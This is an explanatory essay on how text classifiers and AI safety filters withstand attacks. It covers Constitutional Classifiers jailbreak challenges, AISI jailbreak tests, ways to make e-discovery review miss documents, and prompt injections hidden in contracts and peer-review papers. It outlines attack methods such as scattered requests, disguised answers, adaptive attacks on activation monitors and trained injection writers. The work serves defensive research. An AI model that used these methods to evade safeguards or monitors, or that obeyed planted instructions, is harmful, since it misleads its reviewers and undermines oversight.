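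Random deletion suits tasks in which evidence is spread over the whole text, such as recognising the subject of an article. A renewal clause is usually in one place. If the clause has 40 words, about 13% of samples contain none of them. Even if the base classifier flagged all the remaining samples, the correct label would get only 87% of the vote, enough to certify the result against nine changed words. In practice the result would be worse, because two or three words from a clause rarely show what it means.

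The company can improve these odds by lowering the number of votes it requires to flag a contract. *RS-Del* uses adjustable thresholds because people who write malware want it to pass as harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look dangerous. Suppliers have the same incentive. If the company flagged any contract with at least 30% of the votes, a unanimous vote could certify a flag against 23 changed words instead of 13, but more harmless contracts would go to the lawyer.

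*AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary between inputs and derives a certificate from the longest sequence of words that the original and altered texts share. *Text-CRS* (2023) has a separate certificate for word deletion attacks and reports that its radius is large when the text is short. This makes the certificate poorly suited to long contracts.

A certificate that counts changed words can also cover a change that reverses the meaning. A contract that "shall renew" and one that "shall not renew" differ by one word but need different answers. If the company's classifier has a certificate against one changed word on both, it must give them the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Certificates for synonyms avoid this by limiting the attacker to a list of replacements that keep the meaning, but the proof then depends on the list. Roth and colleagues noted that synonym lists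 are unreliable, and a supplier can use phrases that no list contains.

A filter in front of a language model can have a simpler certificate if the attacker may only add text at the end of the prompt. Suppose the filter flags a hostile prompt in its plain form, and the attacker appends up to 20 tokens to disguise it. The developer can run the filter on the whole prompt and on the 20 versions made by removing the last 1 to 20 tokens, and block the prompt if the filter flags any of the 21. One of these versions is the plain prompt, so no disguise of this kind can work. But the false positive rate may be up to 21 times as high, and the proof no longer applies if the attacker puts tokens at the start or rewrites the request.

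### Attacks inside and outside the stated set

A certificate holds within its stated set of perturbations, even against an attacker who knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power. None of the defences that failed in the attack studies could offer this guarantee.

The supplier doesn't have to stay within the set of changes that a deletion certificate covers. He can rewrite the renewal clause, split it between two sections or insert a page of definitions, each of which usually changes more words than the certificate allows. The company can enlarge the set only so far, because deleting more words would eventually leave the base classifier too few to classify the text.

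Supporters of certified defences reply that even a narrow guarantee permanently rules out a class of attacks. Lei and colleagues present certificates as a way out of the cycle of new attacks and new defences. The experiments of Howe and colleagues lend this argument some support, because adversarial training failed to protect their classifiers once the attacker moved the hostile tokens to the start of the message. With random deletion at the 5% rate, if the classifier labels more than 90% of a message's samples correctly, inserting ten tokens anywhere in the message cannot change the classification. The guarantee does not extend to a string of 25 tokens.

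The value of a certified defence depends on what the attacker has to do instead of the attack it blocks. Software can produce short strings of gibberish in bulk, so a spammer who can no longer use them may have to spend more on every message. A supplier has to draft his contract anyway, and rewording a clause to evade the classifier may take his lawyer an hour.

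## Text classifiers against human attackers and in deployment

Researchers can measure how much effort an attack takes by paying people to attack a classifier and timing them. They usually report the time to failure, which is the average time it takes to find one more input that the classifier gets wrong. They don't have to define a set of allowed perturbations in advance, because the attackers may write whatever they like, as real attackers can, and other people judge whether each attack counts.

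### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a classifier that almost never failed. They chose a simple task. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and the classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The injuries stood in for mistakes that a more powerful system must never make.

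The classifier had 304 million parameters and was trained on 166,210 labelled passages. The team attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one. In the first round, contractors wrote passages by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if they thought it described an injury but the classifier gave that a probability below 5%. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the passages from the first. In the third, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

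The three rounds added 18,910 passages, and the team removed the same number of ordinary ones, so any gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount. Other contractors then checked the labels and judged more than half of the handwritten passages in the training set harmless. Many supposed failures were therefore disagreements about what counts as an injury.

The table gives the average time that contractors needed to find a new failure, with 95% intervals.

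| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, but the tool offset most of that gain. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes against the retrained classifier, not much longer than the 20 minutes an unaided contractor needed against the original.

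Retraining didn't make the classifier less accurate on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 described injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Both rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, because the team had set the threshold so low that a probability of about 0.2% was enough to block a continuation. These false positives mattered little for a story generator, which can write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. But a company can't ask for another contract, and at the same false positive rate it would unnecessarily send the lawyer about 750 of every 3,000 harmless contracts it received in a year.

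Two misses in 2,447 means over 99.9% accuracy on injuries, but someone looking for a miss could find one in less than half an hour. The random test also could not show whether retraining had helped, because the classifiers differed by at most one miss. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 passages at a cost of about $10,000, while a contractor using the tool found one for about $8.

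Two further checks looked encouraging. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that contractors had aimed at earlier versions, whereas attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Retraining had apparently fixed old faults without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst passage that fooled the original classifier mentioned a character's missing hand, while the worst that fooled the final version only implied that someone's father had died.

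The team later became much more cautious about its results and regretted the tone of its first announcement. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random passages nor eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character clearly dies a violent death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. The contractors' examples had evidently been mild partly because of their instructions, which were to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. This led them to borderline cases.

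The classifier had also learned little from its attackers. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out passages from the third round as harmless, though most described injuries. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' rewriting. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting those passages, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked. Retraining after every small batch would have forced them to find new ones.

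Ziegler and colleagues did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because their own design choices might explain the weak result. They expected a larger model to do much better, since many failures came from misunderstanding the text, but they also expected it to still misunderstand some things that people understand.

### Training data written from rules

A few thousand labelled attacks is not many for a language model to learn from. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used language models to write the training data as well. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, and wanted to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

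Their method starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that name permitted and forbidden subjects. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers on every listed subject, so the developers know each text's label before anyone reads it. Models then translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another step generates new attacks. The developers add harmless questions from contractors to reduce false positives. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate a new training set.

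Two classifiers learn from this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and after each token estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. A user might try to get around the output classifier by agreeing on a code with Claude, so the input classifier also learns to block prompts that propose one.

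To test a prototype, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack it. The 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best participant got six answers that matched the unguarded model's detail, counting all of that person's reports together.

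Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' self-reported hours, which they say may make it too high.

The bigger problem is that the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary conversations. A filter that refuses so much can more easily withstand attacks, but nobody would deploy it. An improved version, with smaller classifiers and recalibrated thresholds, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

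The evidence for that improved version's robustness at publication came from an automated test, not from thousands of hours of attacks by people. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the unguarded model refused only 14%. Some of the prompts used methods absent from the training data, and some specifically targeted classifiers. But the prompts came from a fixed collection, and no attacker revised them after seeing how this system responded.

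Sharma and colleagues used the same kind of test to measure the effect of scale. They trained classifiers of five sizes and set them all to the same false positive rate. The larger ones caught more jailbreaks, and so did classifiers with more training data. This is good evidence that size and data help classifiers recognise unfamiliar variants, provided that the training data contain generated attacks. Howe and colleagues had found something similar when they moved adversarial tokens a short distance from their usual position. Neither result shows how long a larger classifier would withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

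Anthropic's threat model gives the defender an advantage that the company in the contract example lacks. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs good instructions for nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, and the steps are independent, he gets all of ten steps with probability

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind as an illustration. Independence flatters the defender, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on similar ones. Still, a filter that fails on a minority of questions could be useful against this attacker. The supplier has one clause to hide and needs the filter to fail once.

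### Five quiet days in February

Anthropic then opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week. The challenge had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic considered borderline. The four shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

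Participants spent an average of about 925 hours per success, but all four successes came within two days, after five days without any. That pattern would be unlikely if the filter's failure rate were constant. The participants were probably learning from their failures. The prize money may also have motivated them, since Anthropic announced it only on the third day.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas an amateur with a real recipe would have to try it out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in practice it could have watched for users who repeatedly set them off and retrained the classifiers on those users' attempts. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can take longer than a week.

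Another weakness of this kind of test is that it counts only the jailbreaks people submit. More hours of testing would not fix this. Someone who found a jailbreak but kept it to use or sell would look the same in the records as someone who failed.

### A cheap first reading

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two kinds of attack that got past the paired classifiers. One scatters the forbidden request through harmless material. The other makes the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless when a classifier checks it without the question. Such attacks also make the model perform worse, because they distract it. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This variation worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone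 could find an attack that reduces performance even less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It took 50% more computing than the old pair, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes on about a tenth. A false positive at this stage does not annoy any user, because the second classifier makes the decision, and the first can therefore afford to be suspicious. If the first costs a third as much as the second, the two together cost

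1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43

of what the second would cost on all traffic. More efficient software and newer models reduced the bill further.

The version for general use, finished in January 2026, replaces the first classifier with a linear probe. As Claude writes, it computes many internal numbers for every token. The probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to be high when the conversation is harmful. When the sum exceeds a threshold, which happens in about 5.5% of conversations, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's.

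Red-teamers attacked each version. In the table, a failure is serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Added computing (old pair = 100) | Serious failures found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
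| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a great deal of computing. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it uses about 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4. The paper also reports that refusals fell by 87%, which is correct when compared with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Compared with the old pair in the table, they fell by just under a third, and the version without the probe refused even less.

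The gain in robustness is less certain. The old pair had about 19 serious failures per million queries and the final system about 5, but the second figure is based on a single failure in 198,000 queries. At the old rate, that many queries would have produced 3.7 failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed over time. All three newer designs did better than the old one, so a real improvement is likely, but the order among the three could easily be due to chance.

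According to a footnote in the paper, participants in the reward programme never found a universal jailbreak of the two-classifier version that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's results therefore reflected only what its own participants could do in the time they spent on it. For the version with the probe, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak in January 2026, after 1,736 hours of attacks.

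On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe works only because a very large model has already processed the text, so this result does not mean that a tiny model is enough. The theorem of Ball and colleagues on fast filters does not apply to the probe, because it assumes that a filter has no access to the internals of the model it guards.

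Anthropic argues that a model's internal numbers are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. This may be true when the attacker can't see those numbers. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used adaptive attacks against four monitors that also read a model's internal activity, and detection fell to nearly nothing. The recorded exchanges don't show whether the probe would withstand such attacks, because nobody wrote them to fool it.

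### From ten minutes to seven hours

A developer that pays for its own tests also decides when to stop and what to publish, so outside testers are a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks the safeguards of leading models in cooperation with the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known weakness. For the second, they needed more than seven hours and a new method.

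The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but it compares two systems, and models from different companies can differ nearly as much as models from different dates. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, the latest models from different providers take from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. AISI also found much less progress outside biology and in models whose parameters anyone can download. It had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

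In its report, AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This isn't a clean test of scaling, because capability isn't the same as size and the attacks came from one competition. According to AISI, robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the monitor in front of it doesn't.

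More recent models are vulnerable too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

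The 26 minutes for the injury classifier, seven hours for AISI's second system and 30 hours for the one serious failure of Anthropic's latest system are not directly comparable. A failure in the injury project was a single bad passage, whereas AISI was looking for a method that worked across a whole subject. The times were also calculated differently. Ziegler and colleagues divided all the hours that contractors spent by the number of failures, so their figure includes hours without success. Cunningham and colleagues' 30 hours cover only the person who succeeded. Counting everyone's time raises that figure to 1,736 hours, almost sixty times as much.

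Which of the two matters depends on the attacker. A supplier cares how long he will take to find a working method and how likely he is never to find one. A spammer who can buy a method from whoever finds it first cares only about the price.

### Spam, phishing and the speed of repair

Prizes and time limits shape all these trials. People who send spam, phishing pages and malware have attacked deployed filters for decades without either. Their known methods suggest that few of them behave like the attackers in research papers. The evasive phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found were crude, and researchers tend to be behind the more elaborate evasions on record, such as training a copy of Proofpoint's email filter to find ways past it.

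Attackers would be expected to use simple methods while those still work. A phisher has no reason to compute gradients when blurring a logo is enough, but that doesn't prove he couldn't do more if the filter improved. Software also reduces the effort that elaborate methods take, as the automated searches against language models showed.

Filters for spam survive in use because their owners keep changing them, in an unending contest like the one that Dalvi and colleagues simulated. In such a contest the time to failure is only half of what matters. Suppose that attackers take T hours on average to find a new hole, and that the owner then takes D hours to notice it and retrain. If the cycle repeats, a hole is open for a share of the time equal to

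D / (T + D)

With T at 30 hours and D at 24, the filter is open 44% of the time. Making it ten times as hard to break reduces this to 7%. Repairing holes within three hours instead reduces it to 9% and may be much cheaper. The formula assumes that each repair closes the hole for good, which may not be true. The injury classifier, for example, may have learned to recognise its attackers' style instead of their subject.

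Most of D is usually the time it takes to notice an attack. Recipients see spam and can report it within minutes. Anthropic can look for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers. This would catch someone who learns by trial and error on the live system, but would miss someone who practised elsewhere and succeeds at the first attempt.

When a filter misses a renewal clause in a contract, no one complains. The company learns of the mistake only if someone asks why an invoice has arrived for a second year. Until then, the error is missing from the company's records. Records of malware filters have the same gap, because a malicious program that no scanner flags isn't counted until someone traces damage back to it.

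## Attacks on document review

In the contract example, a supplier tries to get past the company's classifier. In a lawsuit, the company itself may want its classifier to fail. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company with millions of emails may respond with technology-assisted review, using a classifier trained by its own lawyers. If the classifier works well, it may find the evidence that loses the company the case.

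### How technology-assisted review works

The lawyers first label a batch of documents, the seed set, as relevant or not. A classifier trains on this batch and scores every other document by how closely it resembles the relevant ones. The lawyers or their software vendor then choose a cut-off, such as 80%, and treat everything above it as relevant.

Newer systems train in several rounds. In simple active learning, lawyers typically label the documents whose classification is least certain, and the program retrains on those labels. This repeats until the program reaches a set level of performance, and then it classifies the rest. In continuous active learning, the program keeps presenting the documents with the highest scores, and the lawyers read each one. When few of the new documents are relevant, the lawyers stop and treat the rest as irrelevant.

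Finally, the lawyers check the search on a random sample they label by hand. They estimate its recall (the share of relevant documents it found) and its precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant). Parties commonly accept a recall of 70% to 80%. A search can therefore pass while missing a quarter of the relevant documents, and a dishonest party would want the damaging ones to be among those missed.

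The producing party, which hands over the documents, has more control over the review than a supplier who can only write his own contracts. It labels the training data, picks the software, decides when to stop and calculates the results. It may also know which documents it wants to withhold, while the requesting party sees little beyond what it receives. The requesting party also has reason to interfere. If both sides negotiate the seed set, it can press for examples that make the classifier select too many documents, and it can send many overlapping requests to raise its opponent's costs. An employee who expects a lawsuit can interfere before any lawyer is involved.

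American courts have approved technology-assisted review since 2012. They usually let the producing party choose its method, and some require specific evidence of a failure before allowing an inquiry into the search. In *Winfield v. City of New York*, a housing discrimination case, the plaintiffs complained that the city had trained its software badly. The court disagreed in 2017, but it reviewed the process privately and ordered the city to disclose more about the training.

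### Ways to make the classifier miss

Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, list six weaknesses in this process and illustrate them with a patent dispute between Qualcomm and Broadcom. Qualcomm denied taking part in a standards group, the Joint Video Team, because it could have lost its patent rights by doing so. At trial, Broadcom showed that Qualcomm had failed to hand over 21 emails from the group's mailing list, and later searches found thousands more relevant documents. Qualcomm had not used a classifier, but Guha and colleagues ask how one could have helped to hide the emails.

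The seed set is the most obvious target. If its irrelevant examples include many emails from other mailing lists, the classifier may learn that mailing-list emails are irrelevant. Drawing the seed set at random doesn't fully prevent this, because an attacker can first make a thousand copies of each irrelevant email that mentions the JVT. Active learning may not correct the error either, because the lawyers will have few chances to relabel mailing-list emails if the program rarely selects them.

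A party can also change the text that the program receives. Old text-recognition software can garble a key term in a scanned page, and in one demonstration an email saved as a compressed image lost a line when it was converted back to text. Many programs keep only the 20,000 or so most common words. If "JVT" isn't among them, the classifier receives a marker for an unknown word instead, and the documents show no sign of tampering.

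Combining requests can have a similar effect. Suppose Broadcom requests all documents on patent filings (100,000) and all documents on the JVT (21). If Qualcomm trains one classifier for both requests, the JVT documents make up 0.02% of the relevant ones, and it can miss them all with almost no loss of measured accuracy. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that continuous active learning achieved high recall on every part of a combined topic in an earlier simulation, so this weakness may not affect all systems.

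Averages can hide the same failure during validation. If 800 reports and 200 emails are relevant, a search that finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails has a recall of 75%, even though it missed three-quarters of the emails. In its lawsuit against Apple, Epic Games argued that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. Epic said Apple could report a recall above 75% by counting these emails, while its recall on everything else was only 57%.

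Companies that are often sued can also use the labelled documents they keep from earlier cases to learn which settings miss which kinds of document, much as a supplier might practise on his own copy of a detector.

The paper's one simulation concerns the decision to stop reviewing. Guha and colleagues hid the notes of a JVT meeting among 1,329 irrelevant messages on related technical subjects and seeded a simple active learning program with another JVT document. The program requested one label per round and confidently classified the notes as irrelevant until about round 400, so a lawyer who stopped earlier would have missed the only document there was to find. The program still did better than reading in random order, which would have taken about 665 messages on average to reach the notes. But the model was very simple, there was only one target, and nobody had tampered with the data, so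 the simulation doesn't show how often a deliberate attempt to hide a document would succeed.

A larger classifier is unlikely to solve these problems, because the party with a motive to hide documents supplies the labels and measures the result. More training data doesn't help if that party also chooses the data.

### Sanctions and other obstacles

Guha and colleagues nevertheless expect less abuse than this list suggests. Courts already punish parties who alter or destroy evidence, and editing a document to hide it from a classifier is much the same offence. Professional rules also forbid lawyers from concealing evidence.

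Hiding documents completely is also difficult. A biased seed set may steer the program away from most of the damaging emails, but a single one that it still finds can lead the other side to the rest. Witnesses may also mention hidden documents under oath. Broadcom used search terms and such testimony to uncover what Qualcomm had withheld.

The two sides can make manipulation harder still by agreeing on a procedure in advance. They might require a random seed set, the removal of duplicates, and a separate recall figure for each kind of document. The US Department of Justice's model agreements for antitrust cases also let its officials look at documents that the software marked as irrelevant.

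These safeguards work less well when a manipulation looks like an ordinary decision. A short vocabulary, a combined request or an early stop can be a reasonable way to save money, and an opponent would struggle to prove bad intent. Guha and colleagues place several such choices in a grey area that current rules may not punish. They call abuse "highly dangerous and maybe even likely" when nothing deters it, when it is easy to conceal completely, or when the opponent has no countermeasures.

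They base their optimism on legal reasoning, not on a count of attempts. They point out that courts rarely sanction parties over discovery, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure whether a party has complied. The Qualcomm emails are known because Broadcom found them, and there is no such record when a party hides its documents successfully.

Guha and colleagues considered one remedy that replaces the seed set with a written description of the wanted documents, which a model uses to find them. They found no such model in commercial review software in 2022. Contract-review systems now do something similar by giving a language model a contract and a question about it. They don't need a labeled seed set for each question, but the supplier can now attack them with prompt injection.

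### Prompt injection in contracts

In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven publicly available prompt-injection detectors on 683 private contracts and 510 public ones. All three work at Ivo AI, which sells contract-review software, and the private contracts came from a review system in commercial use. They found few documented attacks on such systems, so they wrote their own. Nine attack texts told an automated reader how to treat a contract's service levels, the measurable standards a supplier promises to meet. Some were worded as bluntly as attacks on chatbots, and others read like ordinary clauses.

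The eleven detectors are small classifiers. Most read a contract in 512-token pieces, and the researchers counted a contract as flagged if any piece scored above the threshold. Long contracts therefore produce more false positives. The median private contract had 13 pieces, so if each piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a detector would flag about 12% of clean contracts.

The table shows six of the detectors, a simple text search and two general language models. The last column shows how reliably each one scored the attacked version of a private contract above its clean original, on a measure where guessing would give 0.5.

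| Detector | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Attacked scored above clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.68 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0.37 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.90 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.70 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.73 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0% | 0% | 0.51 |
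| Text search with five rules | 0.3% | 0% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The text search looks for stock phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions. It caught only two of the nine attack texts, but it almost never flagged a clean contract, and none of the eleven detectors beat it on both missed attacks and false alarms. The Horizon Labs detector, whose developers trained it on attacks in documents, did best of the eleven. With its threshold set to flag 1% of clean contracts, it caught 38% of the private contracts that contained attacks. Its score also tended to rise when the researchers inserted harmless text, so part of its apparent success came from responding to the insertion itself rather than to the attack.

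A company that used DistilBERT as a filter would send nearly every contract to its lawyer. The smaller Prompt Guard would raise no false alarms but would provide almost no protection.

### Wording instead of meaning

To find out what triggered the detectors, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences that varied in the action requested, the addressee and the phrasing. Some were instructions to suppress or falsify a finding, while others were harmless instructions to include the contract's effective date in every summary.

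Most detectors' scores depended little on what a sentence asked for. The best detector flagged harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones, and several showed almost no difference. Putting a stock command to ignore earlier instructions in front of a sentence raised most scores sharply, unless they were already near the maximum. ProtectAI v2's scores rose almost as much with "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", an ordinary legal phrase. More than half of the detectors gave a sentence a lower score when it named an AI system than when it said "you", although an instruction to an AI system is more suspicious in a contract.

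Surrounding text also weakened detection. An older ProtectAI detector flagged three of four blunt attacks when given them alone, but only 2% of the contracts containing those three. The more selective detectors missed most attacks written as contract clauses, even without surrounding text.

A company can't easily solve this by buying the detector that tests best, because the ranking can change with the subject of the attacks. When the subject changed from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's score on the private contracts rose from 0.37 to 0.77, and another detector's fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

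### What the larger models add

The two language models judged manipulation using a written test based on an instruction's target and effect. Claude Opus 4.8, the more capable model, ranked every attacked contract in both collections above its clean original. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close at much lower cost, but it also flagged about 80% of contracts containing the harmless request for the effective date.

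Heimann and colleagues then combined Haiku and Opus in a cascade, in which Haiku reads every contract and Opus checks only those Haiku flags. On the private contracts, this removed the false alarms, including those caused by the harmless request, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. The cascade caught 90% of the attacked contracts. Anthropic's filters for Claude save computation in a similar way.

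These results favour larger models, but the models differed in more than size. The language models had been trained on far more text and were told what to look for, whereas most of the small detectors had been built for chat. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 make a closer comparison. The larger, with about four times as many parameters, scored 0.66 on public contracts and 0.73 on private ones, while the smaller scored near 0.5 on both. This is some evidence that size helps, though even the larger version missed most of the attacks.

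The perfect score for Opus also rests on a small test. It covers nine attack texts, each inserted into 60 contracts from each collection. Suppose that a quarter of all the wordings a supplier might try would fool the model. Nine wordings chosen independently would then all fail with probability

0.75⁹ ≈ 0.075

so a test of this size could easily overlook such a weakness. The false positive rates for the language models may be similarly uncertain. Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00% are exactly one and three in sixty, which suggests that the researchers ran the language models on 60 clean contracts from each collection, not on all of them. If so, Opus's zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

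The researchers wrote the nine static attacks in advance and did not revise them after seeing how a detector responded. They also had another language model write attacks on new subjects without seeing the originals, which tests whether a detector can handle unfamiliar wording. Two of the small detectors did much worse on these. But unfamiliar wording is a weaker test than an adaptive attacker, and PIGuard had already failed against most of the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Opus and Haiku might resist adaptive attacks better, but a supplier can write instructions that target them as well as the model that reviews the contract.

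The study measured whether detectors noticed the planted text, not whether the text changed a reviewing model's answer. A vendor of contract-review software has an interest in finding that such systems can be protected cheaply. But Heimann and colleagues released their attack texts and also reported most results on public contracts, so other researchers can check much of the work.

A careful supplier might not give the model any instruction. The researchers wrote three further texts that only claimed that lawyers had already settled the question or that the relevant terms were in a separate letter. The small detectors almost never flagged these claims, and the language models flagged some of them. The study didn't test plain false statements or text hidden by its formatting, such as tiny letters in the colour of the page. It also didn't test the supplier's original plan, to word a binding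 renewal clause so that the reader fails to recognise it.

### Hidden instructions in submitted papers

Academic peer review has a similar problem, and in this case researchers have tested attackers that learn. Some conferences use language models to assist reviewers, and an author can hide instructions in a paper to get a better review. Several groups described such attacks in 2025, including Collu, Salviati and colleagues in *Publish to Perish*.

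In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) first inserted simple sentences into 100 papers from the ICLR 2025 conference, telling the reviewer to ignore weaknesses and raise the score. The average rating from five language models rose from 5.7 to 7.3 out of 10. Ratings rose by 4.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking but only 0.3 for DeepReview, a 14-billion-parameter model built for reviewing. They rose by 1.4 points for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger general model, so size alone did not determine how easily a model was misled.

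The researchers then trained small language models to write the insertions. For each paper, the attacking model wrote several insertions, DeepReview rated the paper with each one, and training favoured those that raised the rating most. After training, the attacker needed only one attempt per paper. This suits an author who can prepare an attack in advance but can't test it on the conference's reviewer.

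The table shows how the trained attacks affected DeepReview and three commercial models that were not used in the training. A wrong acceptance is a paper that the conference rejected but the model would have accepted.

| Reviewer | Rating, clean | Rating, attacked | Wrong acceptances, clean | Wrong acceptances, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReview | 5.38 | 5.91 | 30.1% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 7.54 | 24.5% | 86.2% |
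| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5.24 | 7.41 | 19.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.56 | 6.17 | 32.7% | 51.6% |

DeepReview's figures come from a larger set of papers than the other figures do. An attacker with 8 billion parameters raised its wrong acceptances to 56.4%, while one with 4 billion parameters from the same series raised them to only 48.3%. Larger models can therefore help the attacker too.

The proposed defence, SafeReview, is a form of adversarial training. The attacker trains against the current reviewer, and the reviewer then learns to give each attacked paper the review it had given the clean version. They repeat this for three rounds. Against the smaller attacker, SafeReview reduced the rate of wrong acceptances from 48.3% to 38.2%, which reversed a little over half of the increase caused by the attack. Against the larger one, it reduced the rate from 56.4% to 45.3%. A reviewer trained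 for a single round did only slightly worse, at 40.5% and 46.6%.

Even these modest gains are uncertain. Xin and colleagues prefer to judge a reviewer by how closely its ranking of papers matches the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In their main results, the undefended reviewer scored 0.34 to 0.36 under attack, and SafeReview scored 0.39 to 0.41. But an appendix gives the undefended reviewer 0.414 under their strongest attack, which is higher than any of SafeReview's scores. They don't explain the difference. All these scores are also low, so the model was a poor judge of papers even before the attacks.

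The training order also favoured the defence. In each round of the published procedure, the attacker trains before the reviewer does. The attacks in the final test therefore appear to come from attackers that had not trained against the finished reviewer, though a determined author with a copy of the reviewer could do so.

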